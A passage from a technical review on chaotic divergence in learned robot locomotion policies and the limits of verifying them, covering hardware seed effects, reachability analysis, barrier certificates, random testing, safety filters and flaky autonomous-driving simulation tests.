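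The Humanoid Walk experiment of 2026 comes closest to showing divergence ending in a fall. Young and Pugeault started two SAC policies in the same position. The original fell, and a version fine-tuned for stability stayed upright. With fine-tuning, the average exponent dropped from 0.1918 to 0.0034, but the average return rose only from 919.6 to 939.7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Over three humanoid tasks the average gain was 9%, but most of that came from Humanoid Run, where the new return of 345.5 has a margin of error of 93.5. The effect on falls could be larger than these averages suggest, because they are interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of the runs.

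Besides changing the exponent, the fine-tuning rewarded the policy for following the best of 128 recorded runs, presumably one in which the humanoid stayed on its feet. A policy that learns to copy an upright run will probably fall less, whatever happens to λ. On Walker Walk, the same fine-tuning cut SAC's exponent fourteenfold, to 0.0047, but the return stayed at about 975, so divergence apparently had very little effect on that robot's performance.

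Divergence could still plausibly cause falls. A robot that repeats nearly the same step visits few states, in which its policy has had plenty of practice, but if its steps keep varying, it visits many more and may eventually reach one from which the policy can't recover. A humanoid balances less easily than the Walker, which moves only in a vertical plane, so divergence might well be more dangerous for a humanoid.

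### Seeds and repeat tests on a physical arm

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested learned policies on a low-cost arm that had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball, ignoring two red ones, and drop the green ball in a basket. Most tests had ten attempts, one from each of ten fixed ball placements. One of the methods was Diffusion Policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements.

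With 100 demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none, and the second scored zero again on a repeat test. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 and the second scored 7. The policy that scored 7 scored 2 when it was retested six days later.

Other policies also gave inconsistent results when retested unchanged. In twelve repeat tests, the score changed by 2 out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 placements had a different outcome the second time. Cowling calculates that 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent random draw. Success from a given placement therefore did little to predict whether the arm would succeed from there again.

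Chaos could explain this, but so could other factors. The operator put the balls back by hand, the lighting varied, and Diffusion Policy draws new random numbers for each sequence. Any of these could change the outcome without exponential divergence. At 100 demonstrations, the gap between the two seeds came mainly from how often each policy recovered after a missed grasp. Both usually missed the ball at the first grasp, but the better one eventually reached it in 7 of 10 attempts and the other in only 2 of 20.

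In the most common type of failure, which occurred in 282 of 1,340 attempts, the arm never started because the policy kept commanding positions close to the starting pose. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* gives the counts for SmolVLA, a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. When SmolVLA was trained on 200 demonstrations with four seeds, the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of the ten attempts made with each seed.

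All these policies learned by imitating a human operator, so the results carry over to reinforcement learning only in part. The lesson about measurement does carry over. Cowling estimates that two tests of ten attempts each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The size of the seed effect may not carry over, because every seed in an imitation study learns from the same demonstrations, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy gathers its own experience, which differs between seeds. Diffusion Policy also executed 24 movements over about 0.8 seconds before planning again, while walking policies commonly issue new commands 50 or more times a second. Two of the four imitation methods showed no clear seed effect.

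### Seeds on walking robots

Reinforcement-learning policies trained with different random seeds can behave differently on real robots. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained policies for a 100-kilogram humanoid using three methods and several seeds. All three methods worked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The researchers then tried heavier feet, extra batteries and a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick.

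Every policy trained with the standard method, *domain randomisation*, fell on the mat. This method varies friction, mass and other simulator settings during training. A second method adds random forces instead, and policies from some seeds crossed the mat while others failed or veered badly off course. The researchers' own method applies disturbances that depend on the robot's state, and policies from every seed crossed. The second method is the most informative here because its policies differed only in their seeds, and the differences between them became serious once the ground changed.

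In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) counted unwanted contacts by the four-legged ANYmal-D robot. They trained three policies per method, each from a different seed, and each policy crossed a 25-centimetre step 100 times. With standard training, the robot hit the step with a lower leg in an average of 25.7 crossings per 100, with a standard deviation of 9.1 between seeds. If the policies had the same true collision rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 4.4, so their true rates probably differed. A new training schedule that spent more time on situations with high predicted danger lowered the average to 10.7. The schedule did not target λ, and the researchers did not measure λ.

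Task completion can hide such contacts. Another ANYmal robot with a standard policy completed 49 of 50 trials on a staircase but hit a lower leg in 33. With the new schedule, it completed all 50 without such a collision, although with only 50 trials the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested noise in simulation, more realistically than Young and Pugeault did. On terrain of intermediate difficulty, 4.8% of their best policies' runs ended with the robot's torso hitting something. Doubling the usual range of sensor noise raised this to 7.5%, but most runs still succeeded.

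### Conditions that the policy can't observe

Two runs can also diverge because of a force that the robot's sensors don't measure. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied a frozen walking policy on a robot that also carried an arm. In simulation, they applied sideways forces of 0, 30 and 60 newtons, and the same observed state led to clearly different sideways speeds and roll rates. An engineer who saw only the observations might mistake the effect of the unmeasured force for chaos. Measuring the force would remove much of the uncertainty, whereas in a chaotic loop better sensors extend the prediction horizon only slightly.

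On the physical robot, three pushes by hand moved the tip of the arm 0.40, 0.42 and 0.54 metres away from its target, and it came back each time. The arm therefore recovered from large departures from its expected path, but three pushes provide little evidence about rare falls.

The robot's overall motion was also fairly predictable over short periods. While the robot opened a door, Zhang and colleagues' model predicted its body motion one second ahead with 72% less squared error than a simpler model. Similarly, Li (2026) found in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* that a model of frozen walking policies in simulation explained at least 92% of the variance in how far the robot moved over a short window. Neither result rules out chaos in the joints, since small differences there may barely affect where the body goes.

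### Results from longer routes and harder terrain

At the Tsukuba Challenge 2025, an outdoor robot trial in Japan, a 22-kilogram robot with wheels on its legs covered about 2.8 kilometres of pavement, park and stairs by itself. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues trained its walking policies in simulation with noisy sensors and random delays, as they describe in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W...* (2026). Heat in the hip joints was a major obstacle, and they reduced it by training a gait that regularly lifts the feet.

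Matsuzawa and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which a similar robot covered 8.3 kilometres. People had to intervene for precautionary stops, path-planning failures and errors in the robot's estimate of its position, but falls are not listed among the reasons. Still, completing one 2.8-kilometre route is compatible with a true rate of about one route-ending failure per kilometre.

Humanoids have done less well on difficult ground. In *RPL* (2026), a physical humanoid completed 6 of 10 runs over a whole obstacle course. Some failures came from feet landing near edges. The robot had to place a 21-centimetre foot on 25-centimetre stones, which leaves 2 centimetres at each end, and a little noise or drift exceeded that margin. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar fall after a humanoid stepped on the edge of a stair, and a four-minute walk over several staircases without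 a fall. In places like these, an error of 3 centimetres is enough to cause a fall, so small errors don't need to grow exponentially first.

In simulated trials reported in *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026), a humanoid's success depended heavily on the terrain and the movement. The researchers shifted its starting position by up to 20 centimetres, far more than in Young and Pugeault's experiments. The robot fell in 2.4% of 1,650 trials on uneven terrain. Walking succeeded at least 97% of the time on every type of terrain, but running over 15-centimetre steps succeeded only 30% of the time. The walking results suggest that sensitivity to the starting position isn't enough by itself to cause falls.

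Randomised training probably explains part of the difference between these robots and Young and Pugeault's 2024 policies, which were trained with exact observations and unchanging physics. Such training does little to teach a policy to tolerate errors. But randomisation prepares a policy only for the kinds of variation its designers include, as Cha and colleagues' gym mat shows.

### Real contact and simulated contact

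Simulated exponents are relevant to real robots only if the simulated divergence has a physical cause, as some of it surely does. Zapolsky and Drumwright (2016), in *Particle Traces for Detecting Divergent Robot Behavior*, point out that impacts and friction can change velocities abruptly in rigid-body mechanics itself. If a foot clips a step in one run and clears it by a millimetre in another, the runs diverge immediately. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds that some real phenomena are chaotic, so nobody could reproduce them even with a perfect model.

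Simulators can add sensitivity of their own. Many advance in fixed time steps and register a touchdown only at the next step, so two feet that should land a microsecond apart may land a whole step apart. A physics step in MuJoCo Playground's Walker lasts 0.005 seconds, long enough for a foot moving at 1 metre per second to travel 5 millimetres. The contact forces are approximate too, and *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) warns that an imprecise solution can make real and planned trajectories diverge quickly. A simulator that leaves out loose gears or flexing parts may instead miss differences that a real robot would amplify.

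Rounding also matters. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a calculation of how the motion of a simulated chain of springs depends on the springs' stiffness. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, the result agreed closely with a more precise one for 20 steps. The cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, then fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. Nearly all the disagreement came from rounding in the simulated motion. The paper does not claim that the chain is chaotic. But Young and Pugeault's 2026 exponents are also calculated from derivatives along a simulated run, so rounding could affect them, although an average growth rate may be less sensitive to it than a direction.

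Foot contact can't explain all the divergence even in simulation. Dreamer V3 produced positive exponents on Pointmass and the two Cartpole tasks, which involve no feet or ground impacts. Researchers could test how much contact contributes on the legged tasks by shortening the time step, changing the stiffness of the ground and measuring λ again. If the rate of divergence per second settles as the step shrinks, the divergence comes from the modelled physics and not from the time-stepping. Only tests on hardware can show whether the modelled contact resembles real contact.

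People who test robots already allow for this mismatch. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that the outcomes of single real and simulated runs from the same start may correlate only weakly. It therefore averages 20 simulated runs from starts within a 2-centimetre square around the real start, since the average can be informative even when no single run is.

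### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured divergence and failures together on hardware. Doing so would require many policies for the same robot, with similar average performance but a wide range of exponents. Because researchers couldn't return the robot to exactly the same state, they could search long recordings for pairs of moments when its posture and speed were nearly the same, then measure how quickly the motions that followed separated. Researchers already do something similar with recordings of people walking. They would also count falls, collisions and other departures from the safe set over the same hours of operation.

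Estimating a policy's fall rate to within about a third requires roughly ten falls. Testing thirty policies that each fall once an hour would therefore take about 300 hours of robot time, and safer policies would take far longer.

Even a strong correlation would not establish causation, because a clumsy policy might both diverge quickly and fall often. A better design would give one copy of each policy extra training to reduce divergence, and give a control copy the same amount of extra training on the original reward. If the less divergent copies fell less often than the controls, and the benefit grew with the reduction in λ, that would be good evidence that divergence causes falls.

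## Can a sensitive policy be verified?

Counting falls on hardware takes hundreds of hours and requires letting the robot fall. Engineers would rather show in advance that a policy keeps its machine in the safe set. They can calculate every state the machine might reach, bound how far nearby runs can separate, find an invariant set, or run many random tests. A high Lyapunov exponent badly weakens the first two methods because they forecast many steps ahead. It matters much less for an invariant set, which requires only a one-step check, and it isn't part of the calculations for random testing.

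### Reachable sets

The *reachable set* after t steps contains every state the closed loop can be in, given a set of possible starting states. If the reachable sets contain no unsafe states up to some time limit, the policy is safe for that long from all those starting states, including untested ones.

With a neural network in the loop, calculating the exact reachable set is generally intractable. Verification programs instead calculate an enclosure, a simple shape such as a box that contains the reachable set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a common procedure. The program calculates a new box containing every state the machine could reach in one step from the starting box, then repeats the calculation from the new box. If a box overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may be unable to reach the part that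 overlaps.

Enclosures tend to grow even when the reachable set doesn't. For example, if a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, a square of starting states stays the same size, and the Lyapunov exponent is zero. But the smallest upright box around the tilted square has sides √2 times as long, and in the next step the program rotates and encloses that larger box. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square. This is called the *wrapping effect*.

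A program can also compute bounds that are too wide because it ignores how two quantities are related. The vehicle in its lane moved by the rule 3.9 · x · (1 − x) and never left the interval from 0.095 to 0.975. A crude program that bounds x and 1 − x separately would multiply the largest x by the largest 1 − x, which never occur together, and allow a next position of 3.44. One step later its range would run from about −33 to 13. This calculation would never prove that the vehicle is safe, even though it is. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), analysing the network and the physics separately and then combining the results often made errors compound rapidly.

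In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured the swelling for a simulated rover that a neural network steers past an obstacle. They calculated the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle, allowing for errors in its estimates of position and heading. The set from NNV, an established verification program, was 1.86 times as large as the set from their own method for a forecast of half a second, and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their method calculates, at each point of a grid, how close the rover comes to the obstacle under the worst possible errors. The grid has 100 points for each of three state variables, or a million points in all. With 100 points for each of the Walker's 18 variables, it would have 10³⁶ points.

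In a chaotic closed loop, the reachable set itself stretches, and a tighter enclosure cannot prevent that. At an exponent of 0.16, a set of starting states 0.01 wide grows to a width of about 1 in 29 steps. The set then folds back on itself within the attractor, but a box around it also covers the gaps between the folds. The program can split the starting set into pieces and enclose each one separately, but the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. Keeping every piece below a fixed width requires about 3,000 times as many starting pieces for a 50-step forecast, and about 9 million times as many for 100 steps. These figures count only the direction of fastest stretching.

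*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four current programs on 12 shared benchmarks with neural-network controllers. The table shows some of these results.

| Task | State variables | Control steps | Programs that proved the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | all four |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | two |
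| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | two |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | all four |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none for the full range of starts |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | one, with the starting ranges cut to 40% |

No controller in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons or 12 inputs, and none of the machines had feet that hit the ground. The Walker has 18 state variables and two feet, and each run lasts 1,000 steps.

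A long forecast is sometimes possible, as with the cart and pole. The controller brings the pole to rest, so differences between runs shrink, which partly offsets the swelling. For the quadrotor, by contrast, one program had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Another succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

One inconclusive result involved the docking policy, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure computed by one program "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance between the two spacecraft. The enclosure has very little room to grow, because the fastest, closest start in the starting set is within 0.01 metres per second of the limit. When one team halved the range of starting speeds, its program completed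 the proof.

Training also affects how easy a policy is to verify. The two obstacle-avoiding robots have networks of the same size, but one program took 412 seconds to check the ordinary policy and 2.3 seconds to check the policy trained on sets of uncertain states. Training that makes nearby trajectories converge might also help.

Better programs also help, but not enough to overcome exponential stretching. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a program that can split the set partway through a forecast as well as at the start. On two benchmarks, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces. CLIPPER completed 10 of 12 test cases, more than any of the five other programs tested, but failed on the quadrotor and on docking. At an exponent of 0.16, even a set 1.7 times narrower adds only about three steps to the forecast.

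### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The maximal Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, so it can't limit how much two runs separate over a particular stretch of 50 steps. A *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* can. Let Φ(s) be the state that the closed loop reaches T steps after starting at s, and let J(s) be the matrix of its derivatives, which describes how small changes in the start change the end. The size of J(s), written ‖J(s)‖, is the largest factor by which it stretches any small displacement. The finite-time exponent is

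σ(s) = (1/T) · ln ‖J(s)‖

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, use it to derive a guarantee. Take a convex region of starting states, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and let σ_max be the largest exponent anywhere in it. For any two starts a and b in the region,

‖Φ(b) − Φ(a)‖ ≤ e^(σ_max · T) · ‖b − a‖

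To prove this, we move the start along the straight line from a to b, which stays inside the region because the region is convex. By the definition of σ_max, each small movement of the start moves the end state by at most e^(σ_max · T) times as much. The end state therefore follows a path from Φ(a) to Φ(b) of length at most e^(σ_max · T) · ‖b − a‖, and the straight-line distance between Φ(a) and Φ(b) is no longer than that path.

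If the final gap has to stay below a tolerance ε, an initial error smaller than ε · e^(−σ_max · T) is small enough. This is the prediction horizon worked backwards, with a worst case in place of an average. For an exponent of 0.16 and a tolerance of 0.1, the figures are:

| Steps | Largest growth of an error | Allowed initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 times | 0.02 |
| 50 | 3,000 times | 0.00003 |
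| 100 | 9 million times | 0.00000001 |

For a position in metres, the last figure is about ten nanometres.

An engineer could use this bound to prove safety by simulating one run, checking that it stays at least ε away from the unsafe states, and concluding that every start within the allowed error is safe. The engineer would need a bound for each step up to T, because two runs can separate and come back together before T. The number of runs required is a harder problem. With an allowed error of 0.00003, covering a range of 0.1 takes about 1,500 runs for one variable and about 10⁵⁷ for all 18 of the Walker's variables.

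Nasir and Zenati apply the guarantee to a simulated pendulum that a trained policy swings upright. For starts within 1.6 of the upright resting state, they found a largest exponent of 0.7158 over 20 steps. With a tolerance of 0.05, the allowed initial error is below 0.00000003. Yet they report that every pendulum ended up upright, so gaps between runs eventually closed. The guarantee is probably so weak because the most sensitive start in the region determines the allowed error for all the others. That start might lie where the policy switches between swinging the pendulum one way and the other.

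### Is a sampled maximum a certificate?

The proof requires the largest exponent anywhere in the region. Nasir and Zenati estimated it on a grid by comparing the end states of neighbouring start states, but a grid can miss the point where the exponent is largest.

This can go badly wrong for the system that doubles its state at each step until it reaches −1 or 1. Over 20 steps, the true stretching factor at 0 is 2²⁰, or about a million. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the neighbouring starts 0 and 0.01 end at 0 and 1, so the estimated factor is only 100. For a tolerance of 0.05, we would use that estimate to certify any starting error below 0.0005. The certificate would be false, because a run that starts at 0.0004 reaches 1 on the twelfth step, while one that starts at 0 never moves.

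A high sampled maximum is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is only weak evidence that the true maximum is low. The proof also assumes that the end state changes smoothly with the starting state. This assumption fails if the policy jumps between actions, or if a foot hits the ground in one run but not in the other.

In *Lagrangian Reachability*, Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017) show how to compute a guaranteed bound on how far runs can spread apart. They use interval arithmetic to enclose the derivatives of every run that begins in the starting set, then take the largest stretching factor the enclosure allows. The bound holds for the whole set, but the enclosure can grow, as any enclosure can. They expect the method to work best on systems with stable long-run behaviour.

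*Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents* (2022) bounds the long-run exponent without simulation. It solves an optimisation problem whose bound holds for every trajectory from a chosen set. It avoids simulation because the separation of chaotic trajectories magnifies numerical errors, and the averages often converge extremely slowly. But even an exact long-run exponent would not limit how much the separation grows over any particular 50 steps.

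### When separation is a sign of safety

Young and Pugeault treat a high exponent as a danger sign, but Nasir and Zenati treat a high average exponent near obstacles as a sign that the policy avoids them well. They trained policies to cross small grid worlds and averaged the finite-time exponents over the free squares next to the obstacles.

The idea comes from the study of fluids. Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023) explain in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that high exponents mark structures in a flow that repel nearby particles. A pillar can have a similar effect on a robot's path. If robots that start slightly to the left always pass on the left, and those that start slightly to the right always pass on the right, then paths that begin close together separate quickly without any robot hitting the pillar.

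However, two neighbouring robots also separate if one gets past an obstacle and the other gets stuck against it. Nasir and Zenati's figures suggest that their measure can't reliably distinguish these cases. In a world with a single wall, the average rose from 0.004 before training to 0.099 after 1,200 episodes, as they expected. In a world with scattered blocks, it was 0.0845 before training and 0.0807 afterwards, although the policy had learned to reach the goal. A policy that steers every robot round the same side early enough could also be safe with a low average.

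Their most striking result doesn't depend on the exponents. They simulated a ready-made lunar lander policy from many positions and recorded where the runs ended. The main clusters away from the landing pad had a combined density 3.9 times the peak density at the pad, and no run restarted from those clusters reached the pad. They call the policy demonstrably unsafe. It fails to land from many positions, but a lander that misses the pad hasn't necessarily crashed, and the starts varied only two of the eight state variables. Counting successful landings from the same starts would also have revealed the problem.

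### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

An invariant set makes long forecasts unnecessary. One way to describe such a set is with a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is negative at every unsafe state and satisfies a step-by-step version of Nagumo's condition:

if h(s) ≥ 0, then h(next state) ≥ 0

If this holds for every state s, a machine that starts with h at or above zero keeps it there forever. The proof for the vehicle in its lane had this form. Errors can't compound over many steps because the calculation covers only one step.

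Sensitivity within that single step still matters, since a sensor error could make the policy choose an action that leads out of the set. At an exponent of 0.16, an error grows by only 17% in an average step, but some steps are much more sensitive, such as when a foot lands. The designer has to leave enough margin for the error growth in the most sensitive step, but not for growth compounded over a thousand steps.

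The difficulty lies in finding a suitable set. For a car approaching an obstacle, "not touching the obstacle" is not enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the obstacle it is still in the safe set, but nothing can prevent the crash. A suitable function is the distance left over after braking,

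h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. A controller that brakes fully before h can fall below zero never hits the obstacle.

A walking robot has no equally simple formula. Whether it can still avoid a fall depends on how fast its torso is tipping, where each foot can land next and how much torque the motors have left. The states from which it can avoid a fall make up its viability kernel. The designer is looking for a set of states inside this kernel, but researchers can calculate the kernel itself only for small systems.

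Even with a candidate set, someone has to check the condition throughout it. A program can divide the set into cells and bound the next state for each cell, but a machine with as many state variables as the Walker needs far too many cells. Contacts make the check harder, because a four-legged robot moves differently in each of the 16 combinations of feet on the ground and in the air. If a cell contains both states where a foot just touches a stair and states where it just misses, the next states can be very different, so the program has to use especially small cells there.

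A second neural network can be trained to serve as h, but it guarantees safety only if a separate step verifies the condition, according to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026). The survey notes that the experiments with one such method did not include this step.

Perkins and Barto (2002) note in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no general procedure can always decide whether a controller keeps a system in a given set when the state space is infinite. They avoid the question by restricting the policy's choices before training starts. The designer finds a Lyapunov function L and offers the policy only actions that either take the machine into a target set or lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ.

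For example, if L starts at 3.2 and Δ is 0.5, the machine reaches the target within seven steps, and L never rises above 3.2 on the way. The proof covers any sequence of permitted actions, so it applies to trained, untrained and chaotic policies. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that the restriction may exclude better behaviour.

### Random tests

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

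(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that the policy fails in at most about 1% of runs. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure in 30,000 runs would raise the limit by more than half.

The formula contains neither the Lyapunov exponent nor the number of state variables. Covering the Walker's state space would take 10¹⁸ runs, but testers don't need to cover it to estimate a failure rate. Chaos prevents them from inferring what happens at one start from a run at a neighbouring one, but random sampling doesn't rely on that inference.

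A similar approach can estimate the reachable set of even a chaotic system. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) fitted a region around the end states of 156,626 simulated runs of a chaotic oscillator. Its theorem guarantees with near certainty that a new run has at least a 95% chance of ending inside the region. In a fresh sample, about 2 in 100,000 end states fell outside. The calculation took 39 minutes on a laptop. Unlike an enclosure, the region can leave out rare end states, and those may include the crashes.

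Random tests cover only the conditions they sample. Cha and colleagues' humanoids walked well on the laboratory floor, but more trials there would never have revealed that some of them would fall on a gym mat. The runs also have to be independent, so a thousand steps of one run count as one test. Repeating a simulation adds no information unless something random changes between repeats.

Lin and colleagues found that random tests can miss dangers even under the right conditions. For each of many starting states, they simulated 10,000 runs of their rover with random errors in its estimates of position and heading. The tests missed many starting states from which some sequence of errors within the same limits leads to a collision. Random errors seldom push a rover the same wrong way for several seconds, but the worst sequence does. A clean record of 10,000 runs puts an upper limit of about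 0.03% on the collision rate, but only if the errors are random. A misaligned camera, which produces errors in the same direction every time, could be far more dangerous.

A proof also depends on sampled data if its assumptions come from those data. Lin and colleagues verified a camera-based controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, over a forecast of 20 seconds. They set limits on the camera system's errors using test images from a flight simulator. The proof succeeded for limits that included up to 99.68% of the observed errors. It therefore covers every sequence of errors within those limits, but not the largest errors in the data.

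### Safety filters and recovery policies

Nobody can yet verify most walking policies directly, but engineers can verify a safety filter that overrides them. The filter needs an invariant set and, for each state in it, at least one action that keeps the machine there. If the policy's proposed action would lead out of the set, the filter substitutes a safe one, often the one closest to the proposal. This guarantees that the machine stays in the set, however sensitive the policy is.

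The stopping-distance formula gives a simple filter for a car. Suppose the car is 45 metres from an obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second, and its policy repeatedly commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The filter checks each command ten times a second. Accelerating until the next check would reduce h from 5 metres to 2.2, so the filter allows it. Accelerating for another tenth of a second would reduce h to −0.7 metres, so the filter brakes instead. If it keeps braking, the car stops 2.2 metres short of the obstacle.

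That calculation assumes a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If wet tyres reduce it to 4, the car hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second, even though the filter worked as designed. A more cautious model would prevent this, but the filter would then intervene more often.

A *recovery policy* is a second controller that takes over near the edge of the safe set and brings the machine back. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how a team at Google used one while training a physical four-legged robot. The recovery policy took control when the robot entered a trigger set, which the team defined as states where the robot was close to falling but could still be saved. It handed control back once an approximate model of the robot predicted that the coming states would be safe.

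The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling, but it fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. In the energy-saving task, the recovery policy was active 20% of the time at first and almost never by the end. In the balancing task, its active time dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

These results show that the method can work on a real robot, but they aren't a proof. The team adjusted the trigger set by testing it on the robot with random actions until the robot stopped falling. Yang acknowledges that the theoretical analysis ignores uncertainty in the model and that the team tuned some switching rules by hand.

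A recovery policy also needs a safe state within reach. The balancing robot could often recover by putting its two raised legs back down. A car can usually brake to a halt, though stopping in the middle of a motorway is not always safe. A running humanoid, however, falls over if its motors stop, and it may need several well-placed steps to come to rest. The recovery policy has to take over while those steps are still possible. If it takes over only once the torso is visibly tipping, the robot may already be outside the viability kernel.

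Sometimes a machine can make itself safer by improving its measurements. Lin and colleagues studied a rover whose position error grows while it drives in the dark. Switching on the headlights resets the error but uses a lot of energy. The researchers calculated how long the rover could safely continue without lights from each state, and used the result to decide when to turn the lights on. In simulation, the rover then avoided collisions from starting states that had previously led to them.

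Filters can fail when a machine has to satisfy several limits at once. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, tested a learned safety layer on a simulated cart and pole, with one limit on the cart's position and another on the pole's angle. The layer could correct for only one limit at a time, and sometimes broke one while correcting for the other. It performed poorly even without disturbances. Moving the cart away from the end of its track can tip the pole over, so a filter for this machine needs a single invariant set within both limits.

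## Why the same driving test can pass once and fail the next time

Developers test self-driving software largely in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. An engineer describes a *scenario*, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and a simulator runs the driving system through it. The same software often gets different results in the same scenario, although engineers usually assume it won't. They call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed anything. Flaky driving tests show how often a tiny difference between two runs changes the safety verdict.

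### How often verdicts change

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. Three used CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine, and two used BeamNG.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used standard benchmark scenarios instead. They tested TransFuser++, a neural network that learned to drive by imitation, in the CARLA simulator. They also tested a small network trained by reinforcement learning with PPO in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), they repeated the work with a newer version of CARLA and more scenarios.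 Each CARLA scenario was now a route of about 150 metres with one dangerous event.

| Study | Simulator | Driving system | Scenarios | Share flaky over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA | built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| | CARLA | Pylot, several networks in separate modules | 1,000 | 6% |
| | CARLA | Transfuser, a single network | 100 | 40% |
| | BeamNG | built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
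| | BeamNG | built-in driver, lane-keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA | TransFuser++ | 128 | 31% |
| | MetaDrive | reinforcement-learning driver | 200 | 0% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2026 | CARLA | TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
| | MetaDrive | reinforcement-learning driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. Amini and colleagues count a test as flaky if its verdict switches between pass and fail, and the table gives the rate for the safety requirement whose verdict switched most often. Osikowicz and colleagues count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any kind differs between runs. A car that hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second fails both times, but the scenario still counts as flaky. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail is therefore probably below 44%.

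Even so, some of the changes are serious. In one CARLA scenario from 2025, the test car met a red car at a four-way stop. It crossed safely in some runs and hit the red car in others. Sometimes neither car moved, and in one run the test car tried to force its way out of the deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The 2026 study also compared the runs step by step and found that no CARLA scenario repeated exactly. Still, 124 of the 220 scenarios had the same violation counts in all ten runs, so the differences between those runs did not affect the safety result, much as the control theorists' argument would suggest.

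Osikowicz and colleagues report that the similarity between CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. Their measure multiplies together the similarities of every observation and every action so far, so it shrinks even when two runs differ by a small constant amount. Twelve seconds contain 240 steps and so 480 factors. If each were 99.5%, the product would be about 9%. The decline therefore doesn't show that the difference between the runs is growing, which would be a sign of chaos.

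### Where the differences come from

Game engines run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. One thread may move the traffic while another prepares the camera image. The operating system sets the order in which they run, which can depend on whatever else the computer is doing. If the order changes, the driving system may receive a slightly older image or a car may react one step later.

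The order of operations also affects rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that such rounding contributes to flaky tests. But Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) that rounding errors are the same every time if the program, hardware and order of operations are the same. Rounding can therefore turn a change of order into a change of position, but it doesn't cause the initial difference.

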